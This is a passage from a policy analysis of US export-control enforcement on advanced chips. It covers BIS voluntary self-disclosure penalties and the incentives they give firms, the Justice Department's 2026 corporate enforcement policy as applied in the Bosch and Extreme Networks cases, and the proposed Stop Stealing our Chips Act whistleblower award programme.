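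Silence carries substantial weight in finding a case egregious if the letter governs, but not if the words in brackets do. The drafters more likely intended the second reading, because they failed to update other references too. For example, the factor on exceptional cooperation still rewards steps beyond those in "Factor F", which used to be remedial response and is now the compliance programme. But the director must consider all the applicable factors, so silence can still count under the second reading. A firm's lawyers can't say with confidence whether the threshold is nearer 50% or 25%. The old letters were still in the guidelines on 26 August 2026.

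### Does Factor D discourage firms from looking?

A firm cannot deliberately withhold a violation it has not found, which may give it a reason not to look. Suppose the $100 million violation has happened, nobody at the firm knows, and other costs are zero. If agents discover it first, the firm will pay $100 million. If the firm finds it first, it can disclose and pay $50 million, or stay silent and risk paying $200 million, assuming silence makes the case egregious.

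| Chance of being caught | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking, then taking the cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | $40 million (silence) |
| 40% | $40 million | $50 million (disclosure) |
| 60% | $60 million | $50 million (disclosure) |

A firm gains from looking for violations only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. If the chance is between 25% and 50%, a firm that finds the violation should disclose it, but would have been better off not finding it. Without Factor D, a firm that looked and then stayed silent would face the same $100 million as a firm that never looked, so finding the violation would not leave it worse off. In this model, Factor D encourages firms to disclose the violations they find but gives them less reason to look.

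Other parts of the guidelines give firms reasons to look for violations. Under Factor B, OEE asks whether managers had reason to know of the conduct and whether the firm had arranged its business so that they would not know. Ignoring warning signs can count as recklessness under Factor A. If OEE treated a refusal to look as severely as deliberate silence, not looking would cost *p* × $200 million, and looking would be cheaper whenever *p* exceeded 25%. A firm with a good compliance programme also gets credit when the programme finds a problem and so prevents further violations. A violation that nobody finds tends to continue, with a new penalty for each shipment.

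BIS offers separate protection to companies that buy other companies. If the buyer takes reasonable steps to find, correct and disclose the target's earlier violations, OEE will typically not hold those violations against the buyer when it settles a later case. This makes it less risky to look for violations while lawyers are already reviewing the target's records.

A large chip or server maker could hardly stop checking its exports, because it needs compliance staff to apply for licences and screen customers. It is probably more tempted to skip optional checks, such as an audit of old sales to a distributor that nobody has yet complained about.

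### Discretion and predictability

Firms can act on a calculation like the one above only if they can estimate *D*, which has become harder since 2024. The earlier guidelines attached percentages to some mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first violation. BIS deleted all of these percentages, and OEE now weighs the factors together to decide how far to move the penalty from the base.

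Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) lists this and the end of the caps among several changes that widened OEE's discretion. It concludes that whether to disclose still depends on the facts of each case. The guidelines also give nobody a right to particular settlement terms, even terms OEE has accepted in other cases.

BIS replied that the percentages had misled people. Some factors had a range and others did not, and firms assumed they were entitled to the reductions listed. BIS also argued that no set of percentages could cover every combination of factors. A 25% reduction for a first offence could be too generous if the case involved wilful conduct or serious harm, while other mitigating factors might justify a larger cut.

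This is a fair argument about setting each penalty correctly, but it does not answer the objection about incentives, because a firm decides whether to disclose before it knows how OEE will judge its case. If its lawyers can say only that the penalty on a $100 million transaction will be between $5 million and $50 million after disclosure, the break-even probability could be anything from 5% to 50%, even in the simplest case. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the guidelines in 2016, it said it wanted penalties to be "more predictable and transparent".

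Disclosing firms may also have lost a valuable form of relief. According to Baker McKenzie, a VSD could entitle a firm to have its whole penalty suspended in some non-egregious cases under the older guidelines. OEE can still suspend penalties, but the current guidance on suspension lists factors such as a firm's limited ability to pay and does not single out disclosure. BIS has also stopped letting firms spend part of a suspended penalty on improving their compliance programmes, because it thinks they should pay for adequate programmes themselves.

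### The policy since the change of administration

BIS adopted Factor D and the current matrix under the Biden administration. Both were still in the EAR in late August 2026, and BIS had not amended the penalty guidelines since September 2024. BIS's large chip rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, changed ten parts of the EAR but not the two that contain the disclosure procedure and the penalty guidelines.

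The current leadership publicly emphasizes punishment. In his written testimony of February 2026, Peters told companies to "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences" and did not mention credit for disclosure. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, published in September by the think tank CSIS, reports that penalties have been rising. The regulations still provide the credit, but officials have given firms estimating *D* little guidance on how generously OEE now applies it.

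Peters also asked Congress to consider higher maximum penalties. He contrasted the fixed sum of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million per violation allowed under the separate rules for arms exports. According to CSIS, legislation that could raise fines was pending in September.

The comparison with arms exports matters mainly for smaller sales, because twice the value of any transaction above $600,000 already exceeds $1.2 million. Below that, a higher fixed sum could considerably strengthen the incentive to disclose. For example, if a $100,000 sale would be egregious only if the firm stayed silent, the maximum penalty would be $50,000 with disclosure and $374,474 without it. Based on those maximums, disclosure is cheaper when the chance of detection is above about 13%. With a fixed sum of $1.2 million, that threshold would fall to about 4%, although legal costs would raise both figures.

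To raise the maximum penalty on a $100 million sale, Congress would have to raise the multiple of the transaction's value that sets it. Suppose the multiple went from two to four. If the case was egregious whether or not the firm disclosed it, silence would cost up to $400 million and disclosure up to $200 million, so the threshold would stay at 50%. The threshold would fall, from 25% to 12.5%, only if silence made the case egregious. Higher fines might well deter more violations in the first place, which was Peters's main argument. But they would give a firm that had already committed an egregious violation more reason to disclose it only if OEE kept the penalty for disclosed cases from rising in proportion.

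## Disclosure when the conduct may be a crime

The break-even figures above cover only civil penalties. If somebody at the firm may have broken the rules wilfully, the firm also has to decide whether to disclose to the Justice Department. When OEE refers a case there, a firm that told only BIS will generally not qualify for the leniency that prosecutors offer to firms that report themselves. To qualify, it also has to disclose to the prosecutors and meet their conditions.

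The firm often must decide before it knows whether anyone committed a crime. In the server maker example, the email shows the sales manager knew about the resale, but it may take months of interviews to find out whether the manager also knew it was unlawful.

### From a divisional policy to a department-wide one

The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), which handles export crimes, had its own disclosure policy until March 2026. Under the 2023 version, a firm that disclosed, cooperated and fixed the problem could generally expect no fine and a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to bring charges if the firm keeps to certain terms. The firm still had to give up its unlawful gains. This presumption did not apply if there were aggravating factors. *Voluntary Self-Disclosure of Potential Violations* (2023), by the Departments of Commerce, the Treasury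 and Justice, lists several that could easily arise in a chip case, including particularly sensitive items, end users "of heightened concern" and a significant profit.

NSD could also issue a declination, a decision not to prosecute at all, but it rarely did. It issued the first under that policy to the laboratory supplier MilliporeSigma in May 2024, according to the National Law Review's *Department of Justice National Security Division Announces First-of-Its-Kind Declination* (2024). The second followed in April 2025.

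On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice replaced its divisions' separate policies with a single Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy, which covers all corporate crime except antitrust. According to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control*, the department now presumptively declines to prosecute an exporter that meets the policy's conditions.

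### What the 2026 policy offers

Under Part I of the policy, the department will decline to prosecute a firm that voluntarily disclosed the misconduct, fully cooperated and promptly corrected the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The firm must still give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate any victims.

The National Law Review lists five conditions for a disclosure to count as voluntary:

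- The firm makes it in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department.
- The department did not already know about the misconduct.
- The firm had no existing obligation to disclose it to the department.
- The firm discloses before there is an imminent threat of exposure or of a government investigation.
- It does so reasonably promptly after becoming aware of the misconduct, and it bears the burden of showing this.

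Exporters should write to a dedicated NSD mailbox, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*. Prosecutors must then try to tell the firm "as soon as practicable" whether it is eligible. Under the whistleblower exception described in Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a firm can still qualify after an employee has gone to the department, but it must report as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of the employee's internal complaint.

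The aggravating circumstances are less specific than they were in 2023. Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) lists the policy's examples, which are the nature and seriousness of the offence, egregious or pervasive misconduct, and repeat offending. These examples don't include sensitive goods or worrying customers, but a prosecutor could presumably treat a wilful sale of advanced chips to a Chinese military laboratory as a serious offence. Prosecutors may also decline a case despite aggravating circumstances, so a chip exporter's lawyers can predict the outcome only roughly.

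Part II covers the "near miss", in which a firm cooperated and fixed the problem but fell short only because its good-faith report to the department did not count as voluntary, or because aggravating circumstances warrant a criminal resolution. Unless the case has particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances, the firm will normally get a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range. Part III leaves all remaining cases to prosecutors' discretion.

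### Bosch: disclosure before the inquiry was over

The German engineering company Robert Bosch received NSD's first declination under the new policy in June 2026. According to the declination letter from the Department of Justice (2026), two of its subsidiaries outside the United States sold more than $70 million of sensors and software without a licence to Huawei, which is on the Entity List, between September 2020 and September 2024. The goods were made abroad but fell under the EAR's foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign-made items produced with US technology or with equipment derived from it.

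Bosch's compliance staff were "ill-equipped" to give accurate guidance on that rule. Bosch missed several chances to correct its mistake when other companies pointed out that the rule might apply to their own products or equipment. When Bosch discovered the problem, it began an internal investigation and disclosed the problem to both NSD and BIS before the investigation was finished. It later added 66 people to its compliance organisation.

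Bosch agreed to give up its pre-tax profits of $11,430,098. Prosecutors credited $7,829,069 of its payment to BIS against that sum, leaving about $3.6 million. BIS fined the company $36,184,680, according to the Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. That is about half the value of the sales, which is the most the base penalty can be in a disclosed, non-egregious case. If BIS put Bosch in that category, it gave the company little or nothing beyond the standard reduction for disclosing.

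Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026) cites the case as evidence that prosecutors want to hear from a firm before it has established all the facts. But the declination letter gives no date for Bosch's discovery or its disclosure, so other firms cannot tell how many weeks or months count as prompt.

It is also unclear whether Bosch had committed a crime. The company told prosecutors that it did not believe its mistakes were wilful. The prosecutors decided not to investigate further, partly because they considered BIS's fine an adequate remedy, and they found no aggravating circumstances despite four years of sales to Huawei. This is reassuring for a firm that has made a costly mistake in reading the rules, but a firm whose managers plainly knew they were breaking the law has less reason to expect the same treatment.

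### Extreme Networks: disclosure days before publication

Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that Extreme Networks, a US maker of networking equipment, missed a declination because of its timing. Between March 2018 and March 2022, the company's Russian subsidiary filled 11 orders for MMZA, a Russian maker of anti-aircraft missiles whose parent company was sanctioned. Some employees in Russia allegedly hid the customer's identity from Extreme's compliance staff.

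The staff had many chances to notice. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, examined nine of the orders. Each named a different Russian company as the end user, but seven gave MMZA's email addresses or Moscow office as the destination, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685* (2026). In late 2020 Extreme twice asked a distributor for the end user's website, and both times it received MMZA's. Extreme accepted the explanation that this was a mistake.

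In April 2022 an employee complained internally that Extreme was selling to Russian military manufacturers. Extreme investigated with outside lawyers and, by its own account in Reuters' *How a US firm supplied networking technology*, found nothing to corroborate the claims. Several months later it received further allegations and reopened the inquiry. The inquiry was still running in October when a journalist contacted the company with new information suggesting that the Russian employees had acted wilfully. Extreme disclosed to NSD a few days before the article appeared.

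The Justice Department found that Extreme had disclosed because publication was imminent, so the disclosure did not meet the policy's conditions. The department still gave significant weight to the company's earlier efforts to investigate incomplete allegations. It also credited Extreme with producing nearly 400,000 documents and closing the Russian subsidiary. In October 2026, four years after the disclosure, Extreme received the first near-miss agreement. The company must pay a fine of $487,861 and forfeit the same amount. The agreement lasts three years, slightly longer than the policy calls for.

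OFAC treated the same disclosure as voluntary. It considered the case egregious and found that Extreme had recklessly disregarded the sanctions, but it started from half the statutory maximum of $3,399,300 because Extreme had come forward. It then reduced that amount by 10%, to $1,529,685. OFAC also counted the criminal fine towards that penalty, so Extreme will pay the two departments about $2.02 million in total, on sales of less than $500,000.

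Because OFAC gave Extreme credit for the criminal fine, a declination would have left its total bill unchanged, assuming the same forfeiture. Extreme would have paid no criminal fine but owed OFAC $487,861 more. The late disclosure therefore seems not to have increased the bill, but it brought three years of reporting and compliance duties and the risk of prosecution if Extreme breaks the agreement.

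Extreme would have had a better claim to a declination if it had written to NSD when it reopened its inquiry, before the journalist called. Prosecutors might still have asked why it had not written in April. New allegations credible enough to justify a second inquiry are probably also a good reason for such a firm to notify NSD.

The near-miss route makes waiting less risky, which could tempt some firms to delay disclosure until a reporter or an agent is close to discovering the conduct. The good-faith requirement limits this, since a firm that had confirmed a crime and not reported it would find it hard to claim it was still investigating. Without the near-miss route, a firm that had missed its chance of a declination would have much less reason to come forward.

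Neither case shows whether the 2026 policy encourages disclosure. Extreme disclosed more than three years before the policy existed. Bosch very probably disclosed under the old policy, since its declination came three months after the new one.

### Telling one agency and not another

The government's offers overlap, but a firm can qualify for one and miss another.

| | BIS | Justice Department | OFAC |
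|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the disclosure | OEE | For export cases, NSD | OFAC, though it may accept a disclosure to another agency |
| When it is too late | A US agency has learned the same from another source and opened an inquiry | The department already knows, or exposure or an investigation is imminent | OFAC or another agency has already discovered the violation |
| Main benefit | Base penalty halved | No prosecution, but the firm gives up its gains | Base penalty halved |

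A call from a journalist can disqualify a firm at the Justice Department without affecting its position at the other two agencies, as happened to Extreme.

BIS's 180-day period for the full narrative also does not bind prosecutors. Suppose the server maker notifies OEE on 1 March and plans to decide whether to disclose to NSD when it finishes its narrative in August. OEE may well send the case to prosecutors before then, and they would already know about the misconduct. Even if OEE does not, the maker would have to show that waiting until August was reasonably prompt. A firm that tells only BIS also cannot count on near-miss treatment, which depends on a good-faith report to the Justice Department. Paul, Weiss notes that prosecutors may still consider a disclosure made only to BIS when they assess the firm's cooperation or remedial steps.

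Disclosing only to the Justice Department is no safer. The firm would not have filed a VSD with OEE, so its base penalty would not be halved, and it might face a higher one for deliberately not disclosing. BIS would probably find out, because its agents help NSD investigate export cases, as they did with Bosch.

A firm with credible signs of wilfulness should therefore usually notify both BIS and NSD on the same day. The decision is harder for a firm that thinks its employees made an honest mistake, because writing to NSD may start a criminal inquiry into something BIS would have settled with a warning letter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a declination would cost such a firm $4 million in surrendered profits and legal fees, and a prosecution would cost it $60 million. If the firm were sure of getting the declination, it should tell NSD whenever it puts the chance of prosecution after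 a BIS-only disclosure above 4/60, or about 7%. The threshold rises as the firm becomes less sure of the declination.

### What a guilty executive stands to lose

A company that discloses can avoid charges even if its employees go to prison. Neither the Bosch letter nor the Extreme agreement protects individuals. This is deliberate. When it announced the 2026 policy, the Department of Justice said that encouraging companies to come forward lets it "quickly pursue culpable individuals".

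The Universities Space Research Association (USRA), a NASA contractor, was the second firm to receive a declination under the old NSD policy. An employee named Soong had used an intermediary to conceal an illegal export and then fabricated evidence of having vetted the buyer. USRA discovered this, reported it to NSD and cooperated. According to the Department of Justice's *In re Universities Space Research Association*, Soong pleaded guilty and was sentenced in April 2023 to 20 months in prison. Two years later the department announced that it would not charge USRA.

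An executive in Soong's position has strong reason to oppose disclosure. Shareholders benefit from what the company saves by disclosing, while the executive risks losing a job and, in the worst case, a long prison sentence. Senior management must authorise a VSD, so that executive may help decide whether to disclose, and a more generous offer to the company does little to change their mind.

At a large company, the board, the general counsel or outside lawyers can overrule a guilty executive, but nobody at a small distributor can overrule an owner who arranged the illegal sale. The offer is therefore likely to bring in cases where the suspects are junior or work far from headquarters. USRA reported one employee, and the suspects at Extreme were a small group at a subsidiary.

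### Can foreign firms rely on the offer?

The Bosch case shows that a foreign company can use the policy, even for goods made in other countries and sold by its foreign subsidiaries. In *DOJ’s National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination*, Best, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) also see the case as a sign that US authorities are still focused on export controls.

Prosecutors may still reopen the Bosch case if they learn something that changes their assessment, and their declination letter does not bind German or other foreign authorities. A foreign firm must also realise that US law applies to it before it can disclose anything. Bosch's specialists got this wrong for years. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) advises companies inside and outside the United States to check that their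 compliance staff understand the foreign direct product rule.

How much the offer is worth depends on what the US government could do to the firm. A company that has American customers or needs American parts has a lot to lose from a prosecution or an order cutting off its supplies. A reseller with no US business, whose staff never travel there, has much less reason to give up its profits for a declination.

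## Reports about others: competitor tips and rewards for insiders

A reseller that would never report its own violations may still have competitors, suppliers and employees who know about them. Since 2023 BIS has promoted leniency for firms that report others, and Congress is considering a bill that would pay individuals for such information.

### Credit for reporting another firm

The second half of the April 2023 memorandum dealt with violations by other parties. Axelrod wrote that a strong compliance programme should include a way to report them to OEE as well as a procedure for self-disclosure. A firm can contact OEE directly or use BIS's confidential reporting form. If OEE later brings a case against that firm, it will count the tip as a mitigating factor, even if the case is unrelated to the tip. Steptoe adds that the tip must have led to enforcement action.

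Baker McKenzie points out that this credit was not entirely new, because the penalty guidelines already treated "exceptional cooperation with OEE" as a mitigating factor. Under that factor, OEE considered whether a firm had made substantial voluntary efforts to provide information, such as tips that led to action against others. The memorandum added an assurance that firms could rely on this credit. When BIS wrote the memoranda into the EAR in September 2024, credit for tips remained part of exceptional cooperation. But without the old percentages, a firm cannot know in advance how much a successful tip will reduce its penalty.

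A tip requires much less work than a VSD because the firm has no narrative to write, no 180-day deadline and no past exports to review. Suppose the server maker in the earlier example had no email showing that its sales manager knew about the resale to Shenzhen, and had learned of the resale only from the request for a spare part. It would have no violation of its own to disclose, and it could simply send OEE the request, the distributor's purchase order and the serial numbers. It would presumably have to give its name if it wanted credit later.

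The maker could also say nothing, since Factor D does not cover a failure to report others. BIS offers a reward for tips but does not penalize withholding them.

### What a firm gains from a tip

The credit has value only if the tip succeeds and the firm later breaks the rules itself. Suppose a firm puts the chance that its tip will lead to enforcement at 30%, and the chance that it will later face a $2 million penalty at 10%. If the credit would reduce that penalty by 20%, the tip is worth

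0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $2 million = $12,000.

The credit might be worth less than the legal fees for reviewing the tip before it is sent. It would be worth nothing to a firm that expects no violations, and it is worth most to firms that expect to face enforcement themselves.

Lost sales are usually a stronger motive. Suppose a rival ignores the rules, undercuts the firm and takes $20 million of its sales each year, costing it $2 million in annual profit. If a tip has a 30% chance of stopping the rival, and the firm would then recover half of the lost sales, the tip is worth an expected $300,000 each year, which is 25 times the credit.

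This motive is weaker when nobody could have made the sale lawfully. Seagate, a hard drive maker, kept selling to Huawei after its main competitors stopped. A tip from one of them might have ended those sales, but it would not have let the competitor sell to Huawei. The same is true of the most advanced chips, which no US firm can normally sell to China. An honest seller gains only indirectly from stopping a smuggler of those chips, for instance if the smuggler was also buying up scarce supply.

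BIS probably gave exporters a stronger motive to report smugglers in January 2026, when it made it possible to get licences for chips up to roughly the H200's level. An exporter with a licence now competes with smugglers for some of the same Chinese buyers and has to meet conditions that the smugglers ignore, so it may lose a lawful sale for every chip smuggled.

### Bad tips and missing ones

A firm that profits when its rival is under investigation has a reason to report even weak suspicions. A baseless tip may still force the rival to hire lawyers and answer questions. OEE gives no credit for a tip that does not lead to enforcement action, but that does not deter a firm whose aim is to win back customers. A deliberate lie is riskier because making false statements to BIS is a violation.

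Honest mistakes are probably more common. A competitor may see a rival's servers in a Chinese data centre without knowing whether BIS licensed the sale, since licences are confidential. It also cannot see who owns the rival's customer or what the customer said about its plans.

Agents have to sort these tips from the useful ones. A competitor's tip adds to *H*, the hours spent handling reports, but usually adds little to *S*, the hours saved, because the competitor does not have the rival's files, whereas a disclosing firm hands over its own records. Suppose OEE receives 100 competitor tips, spends five hours on each and finds four useful leads. If the tips save no investigative work, each lead has taken 125 hours.

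Suppliers often have better evidence than competitors, but they would be reporting their own customers. A server maker that reports a distributor may lose the account, and other distributors may hear about it. Agents may also ask why the maker missed the warning signs. These risks matter most while the maker only has a suspicion. Once it knows about an illegal resale, the ban on acting with knowledge of a violation bars it from servicing those machines, and further sales to the distributor would be hard to defend. It then has less business to lose by reporting, but the chips may have been in China for months.

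### Treasury awards and the cases they miss

An employee who reports an employer does not benefit from a credit against corporate penalties. BIS has no programme to pay these employees, so in the 2023 memorandum it referred them to the Justice Department and to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects information on money laundering.

FinCEN's whistleblower programme dates from 2020 and has covered sanctions violations since 2022. It can pay for information that leads to successful enforcement, and its awards can extend to "related actions", which may include export cases. *Issue Brief*, a paper on the whistleblower bill by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, identifies two large gaps. The Treasury or the Justice Department must take action, so a civil penalty from BIS alone does not qualify. The programme also excludes export violations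 that have no clear connection to money laundering or sanctions.

Many chip cases may not qualify for a FinCEN reward, because they involve no sanctions violation, because BIS settles them without prosecutors, or both. Extreme Networks' sales to a Russian missile maker broke sanctions, so an employee with evidence of them would have had a plausible claim to a reward. But selling servers to a Chinese company on the Entity List can violate the EAR without violating any sanctions. If BIS settled such a case for $50 million and prosecutors did not pursue it, the employee who reported it would get nothing from FinCEN.

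### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would close this gap by requiring the Commerce Department to run its own award programme. The programme would cover violations involving any item subject to the EAR, not only chips. BIS would have 120 days after enactment to set it up.

Under the bill, any individual can claim an award, including a foreign citizen, and several people can report jointly. Companies cannot, so a server maker that reports a rival would still receive only the penalty credit, although one of its engineers could apply for an award. The bill excludes federal employees doing their jobs and people on the Entity List, the Treasury's main sanctions list or BIS's list of people denied export privileges, but it does not exclude people who took part in the violation.

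To qualify for a reward, a person must provide "original" information, which means it comes from their own knowledge or analysis and BIS does not already have it from another source. It cannot come solely from news reports, court hearings or government documents, unless the person was the source for them. The person must also volunteer it before any official asks. Because analysis counts, a researcher who traced smuggled chips through shipping records might qualify without having worked for the smuggler.

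BIS must decide within 60 days whether a report is credible and, if it is, open a formal investigation. It must update the informant at least every 90 days, though it can withhold anything that would compromise the investigation. It can bar people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

If an informant's information leads to a fine, BIS may pay the informant between 10% and 30% of the amount it collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The informant must have submitted it under penalty of perjury. If BIS fined a company $60 million but collected only $40 million, the award would be between $4 million and $12 million. The bill as introduced required a penalty of more than $1 million, but the text the Senate passed has no minimum penalty.

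The bill says the programme should also reward information leading to the forfeiture of property, but its rules on eligibility and amounts mention only fines. An informant who helped agents seize a container of chips would apparently get nothing if the case produced no fine.

Compliance staff and auditors generally cannot receive an award for information they learned through that work. The bill makes an exception if at least 120 days have passed since they gave the information to their supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer. They can also claim an award if they reasonably believed the firm was obstructing an investigation, or that reporting was necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". The financial-harm exception suits securities fraud better than chip smuggling, which may earn the firm a profit while it harms national security.

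The same exceptions apply to people who obtained their information through a crime, which would otherwise disqualify them. An employee who stole documents might therefore become eligible 120 days after showing them to a supervisor. IAPS considers this too broad.

A person can report anonymously, directly or through a lawyer, but BIS can require a name before it pays a reward. Commerce officials must keep the informant's identity confidential, with exceptions that include disclosure to a defendant in a public proceeding. They can also share the informant's identity with other agencies and foreign police, with whatever assurances of confidentiality Commerce considers appropriate. Sharing it with foreign police might alarm informants in countries where officials are close to the smugglers.

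The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing a whistleblower for reporting. An employee who faced retaliation could sue in a US district court for reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. But the bill defines a whistleblower as somebody who has given information to Commerce, so it may not protect an employee fired for complaining internally before contacting the government. It would also be of little practical help to a warehouse worker at a reseller in Malaysia.

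Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would receive the fines that BIS collects in cases based on whistleblowers' information. BIS could also use the fund to review and investigate reports, and to support export enforcement in general once it had paid all outstanding awards. At the end of each year, money not needed for awards would go to the Treasury. BIS would have to pay for the programme from its ordinary budget until the fund received its first fines.

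### Two versions, and a defence bill

The House has its own version, which Representative Tom Kean introduced in late 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with amendments on 22 April 2026 by 43 votes to 1, as wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page that tracks the bill, records. In June, Kean (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. It differs from the Senate's text in several ways that would matter to an informant:

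| | Senate text, May 2026 | Kean's proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fine | None | More than $1 million |
| Duty to pay an award | BIS may pay | BIS must pay |
| Firm tells BIS before the employee does | Employee apparently gets nothing | Employee can qualify as the original source |
| Retaliation after a purely internal report | Protection unclear | Protected |
| Successful cases brought by other agencies | No award | Award at BIS's discretion |
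| Money the fund can keep | Enough for outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

Kean's version also makes clear that people can claim rewards for violations that predate the law, if they report them after it takes effect. That could bring in evidence about chips smuggled in the first years of the controls.

The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's version was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). That month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the legislation, apparently the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

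*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act, to the defence bill. The leaders expected to release the final text within days. The whistleblower bill does not seem to be one of the three. In early December 2026, it had passed the Senate and a House committee but had no confirmed place in the defence bill. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

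### The case for paying insiders

Supporters of rewards argue that BIS's main problem is a lack of information. IAPS argues that neither the agency nor the industry knows much about when and where chips are diverted, or who diverts them, but that people who work for distributors, resellers and data centres often do. It notes that an anonymous tip led the Singaporean authorities to arrest three people in 2025 over servers worth $390 million, although no award was on offer.

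Their model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes how insiders revealed that Merrill Lynch, a brokerage, was using billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. The firm paid $415 million in 2016, and the SEC later awarded three informants $83 million, or 20% of that sum.

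The SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion in awards by mid-2025. Since each award is between 10% and 30% of the penalty, Grunewald calculates that informants contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS, where Grunewald works, gives a figure of over $6 billion for the past decade. Neither figure measures what the awards achieved, because the SEC might have found some of those violations anyway, and some informants would have come forward without payment. Grunewald also cites research suggesting that the programme reduced fraud in financial reporting and deterred insider trading, but describes its effect on violations as "understudied".

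A BIS programme would probably be smaller and more erratic than the SEC's. According to IAPS, the median annual total of civil and criminal export penalties since fiscal 2011 is $29 million. If whistleblower tips had led to all the penalties in such a year, awards would have totalled $2.9 million to $8.7 million, whereas the SEC's have averaged about $150 million a year. But one large case can bring in more than many ordinary years combined. An informant in a case like Applied Materials', which settled for $252 million, could have received $25 million to $76 million.

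People might risk their careers for payments on that scale, provided they don't have to wait too long. Grunewald warns that slow decisions have weakened other whistleblower programmes. The Merrill Lynch informants received their awards two years after the settlement, and BIS investigations can take years before a company pays anything.

### Can BIS handle the reports?

Grunewald accepts that BIS would have to hire people to review reports. He and IAPS expect the programme to pay for itself, partly because BIS already collects enough in fines to get it started. But the bill the Senate passed puts fines into the fund only if they come from whistleblower cases, so BIS could not count on its existing fines to start the programme. The Applied Materials fine, for example, would have gone into the fund only if a whistleblower had prompted the case. BIS might have to investigate reports from its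 existing budget for years before the fund received anything.

Investigating the credible reports may take more work than reading all of them. If BIS received 1,000 reports a year and spent four hours reading each, it would need 4,000 hours, or about two full-time employees. If 50 were credible and each took 400 hours to investigate, BIS would need another 20,000 hours, equivalent to ten agents, which is about the size of one of its field offices.

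The bill would also limit BIS's freedom to choose its cases by requiring it to open a formal investigation into every credible report, however small the violation, while other leads waited. Kean's $1 million minimum would help indirectly by giving people less reason to report minor violations.

IAPS replies that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and context, and that BIS is gaining staff after a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026. The point about quality is persuasive, because an employee who can produce the distributor's emails saves agents far more time than a competitor with a suspicion, and the bill would encourage informants to collect evidence by having BIS pay more for useful information. But Kessler still described a backlog in July 2026, well into that fiscal year.

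Because BIS could spend any surplus in the fund on general enforcement, it would have a financial reason to pursue cases that produce large fines. IAPS wants to restrict the money to awards and running the programme, but the Senate kept the broader wording.

### Will insiders bypass their employers?

Companies worry that employees will take a problem to the government rather than let the compliance department fix it. The SEC's experience is fairly reassuring. IAPS reports that three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report internally. But the SEC encourages internal reporting. It rewards people who raise the matter at work first and can still pay them if the company then reports itself.

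Under the Senate's text, an employee who reported internally first could lose the entire reward. Suppose a logistics clerk finds evidence of an illegal sale and tells the compliance department, which investigates and files a VSD. BIS now knows about the violation from another source, so the clerk's information is no longer original. A well-advised clerk would go to BIS first, or report to BIS and the compliance department on the same day.

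Kean's version mostly fixes this, since the clerk would still count as the original source. But the clerk would gain by reaching BIS before the company, because the award is a share of the fine and a VSD halves the base penalty. If a VSD cut the fine from $100 million to $50 million, the clerk's award would fall from $10–30 million to $5–15 million.

Companies also fear false or exaggerated claims. The requirement to report under penalty of perjury should deter outright lies, and an informant gets nothing unless BIS collects a fine. Some critics suggest that people might stage violations so they can report them. Grunewald answers that conspirators would lose money, because the award is only a fraction of the fine. An employee could profit by tricking an employer into a violation, but Grunewald knows of no such case in comparable programmes.

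### Fines that BIS cannot collect

The most serious weakness is in cases of smuggling through small companies abroad. Suppose an employee of a reseller in Malaysia proves that the company sent $100 million of servers to China. BIS could impose a fine of up to $200 million, but the reseller has no US assets and perhaps a few million dollars in the bank. The employee would receive a share only of what BIS collects, which could be nothing. BIS could also add the reseller to the Entity List, which might stop further shipments but would not fund a reward.

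Supporters acknowledge the problem but reply that many of the companies involved, including major server makers and distributors, are based in the United States, and that many foreign companies have assets, customers or banks there. The Malaysian employee might also know that a manager at the US supplier had approved the scheme, in which case BIS could fine a company able to pay. But if the smugglers deceived the supplier, the people who know most about the smuggling have the least chance of an award.

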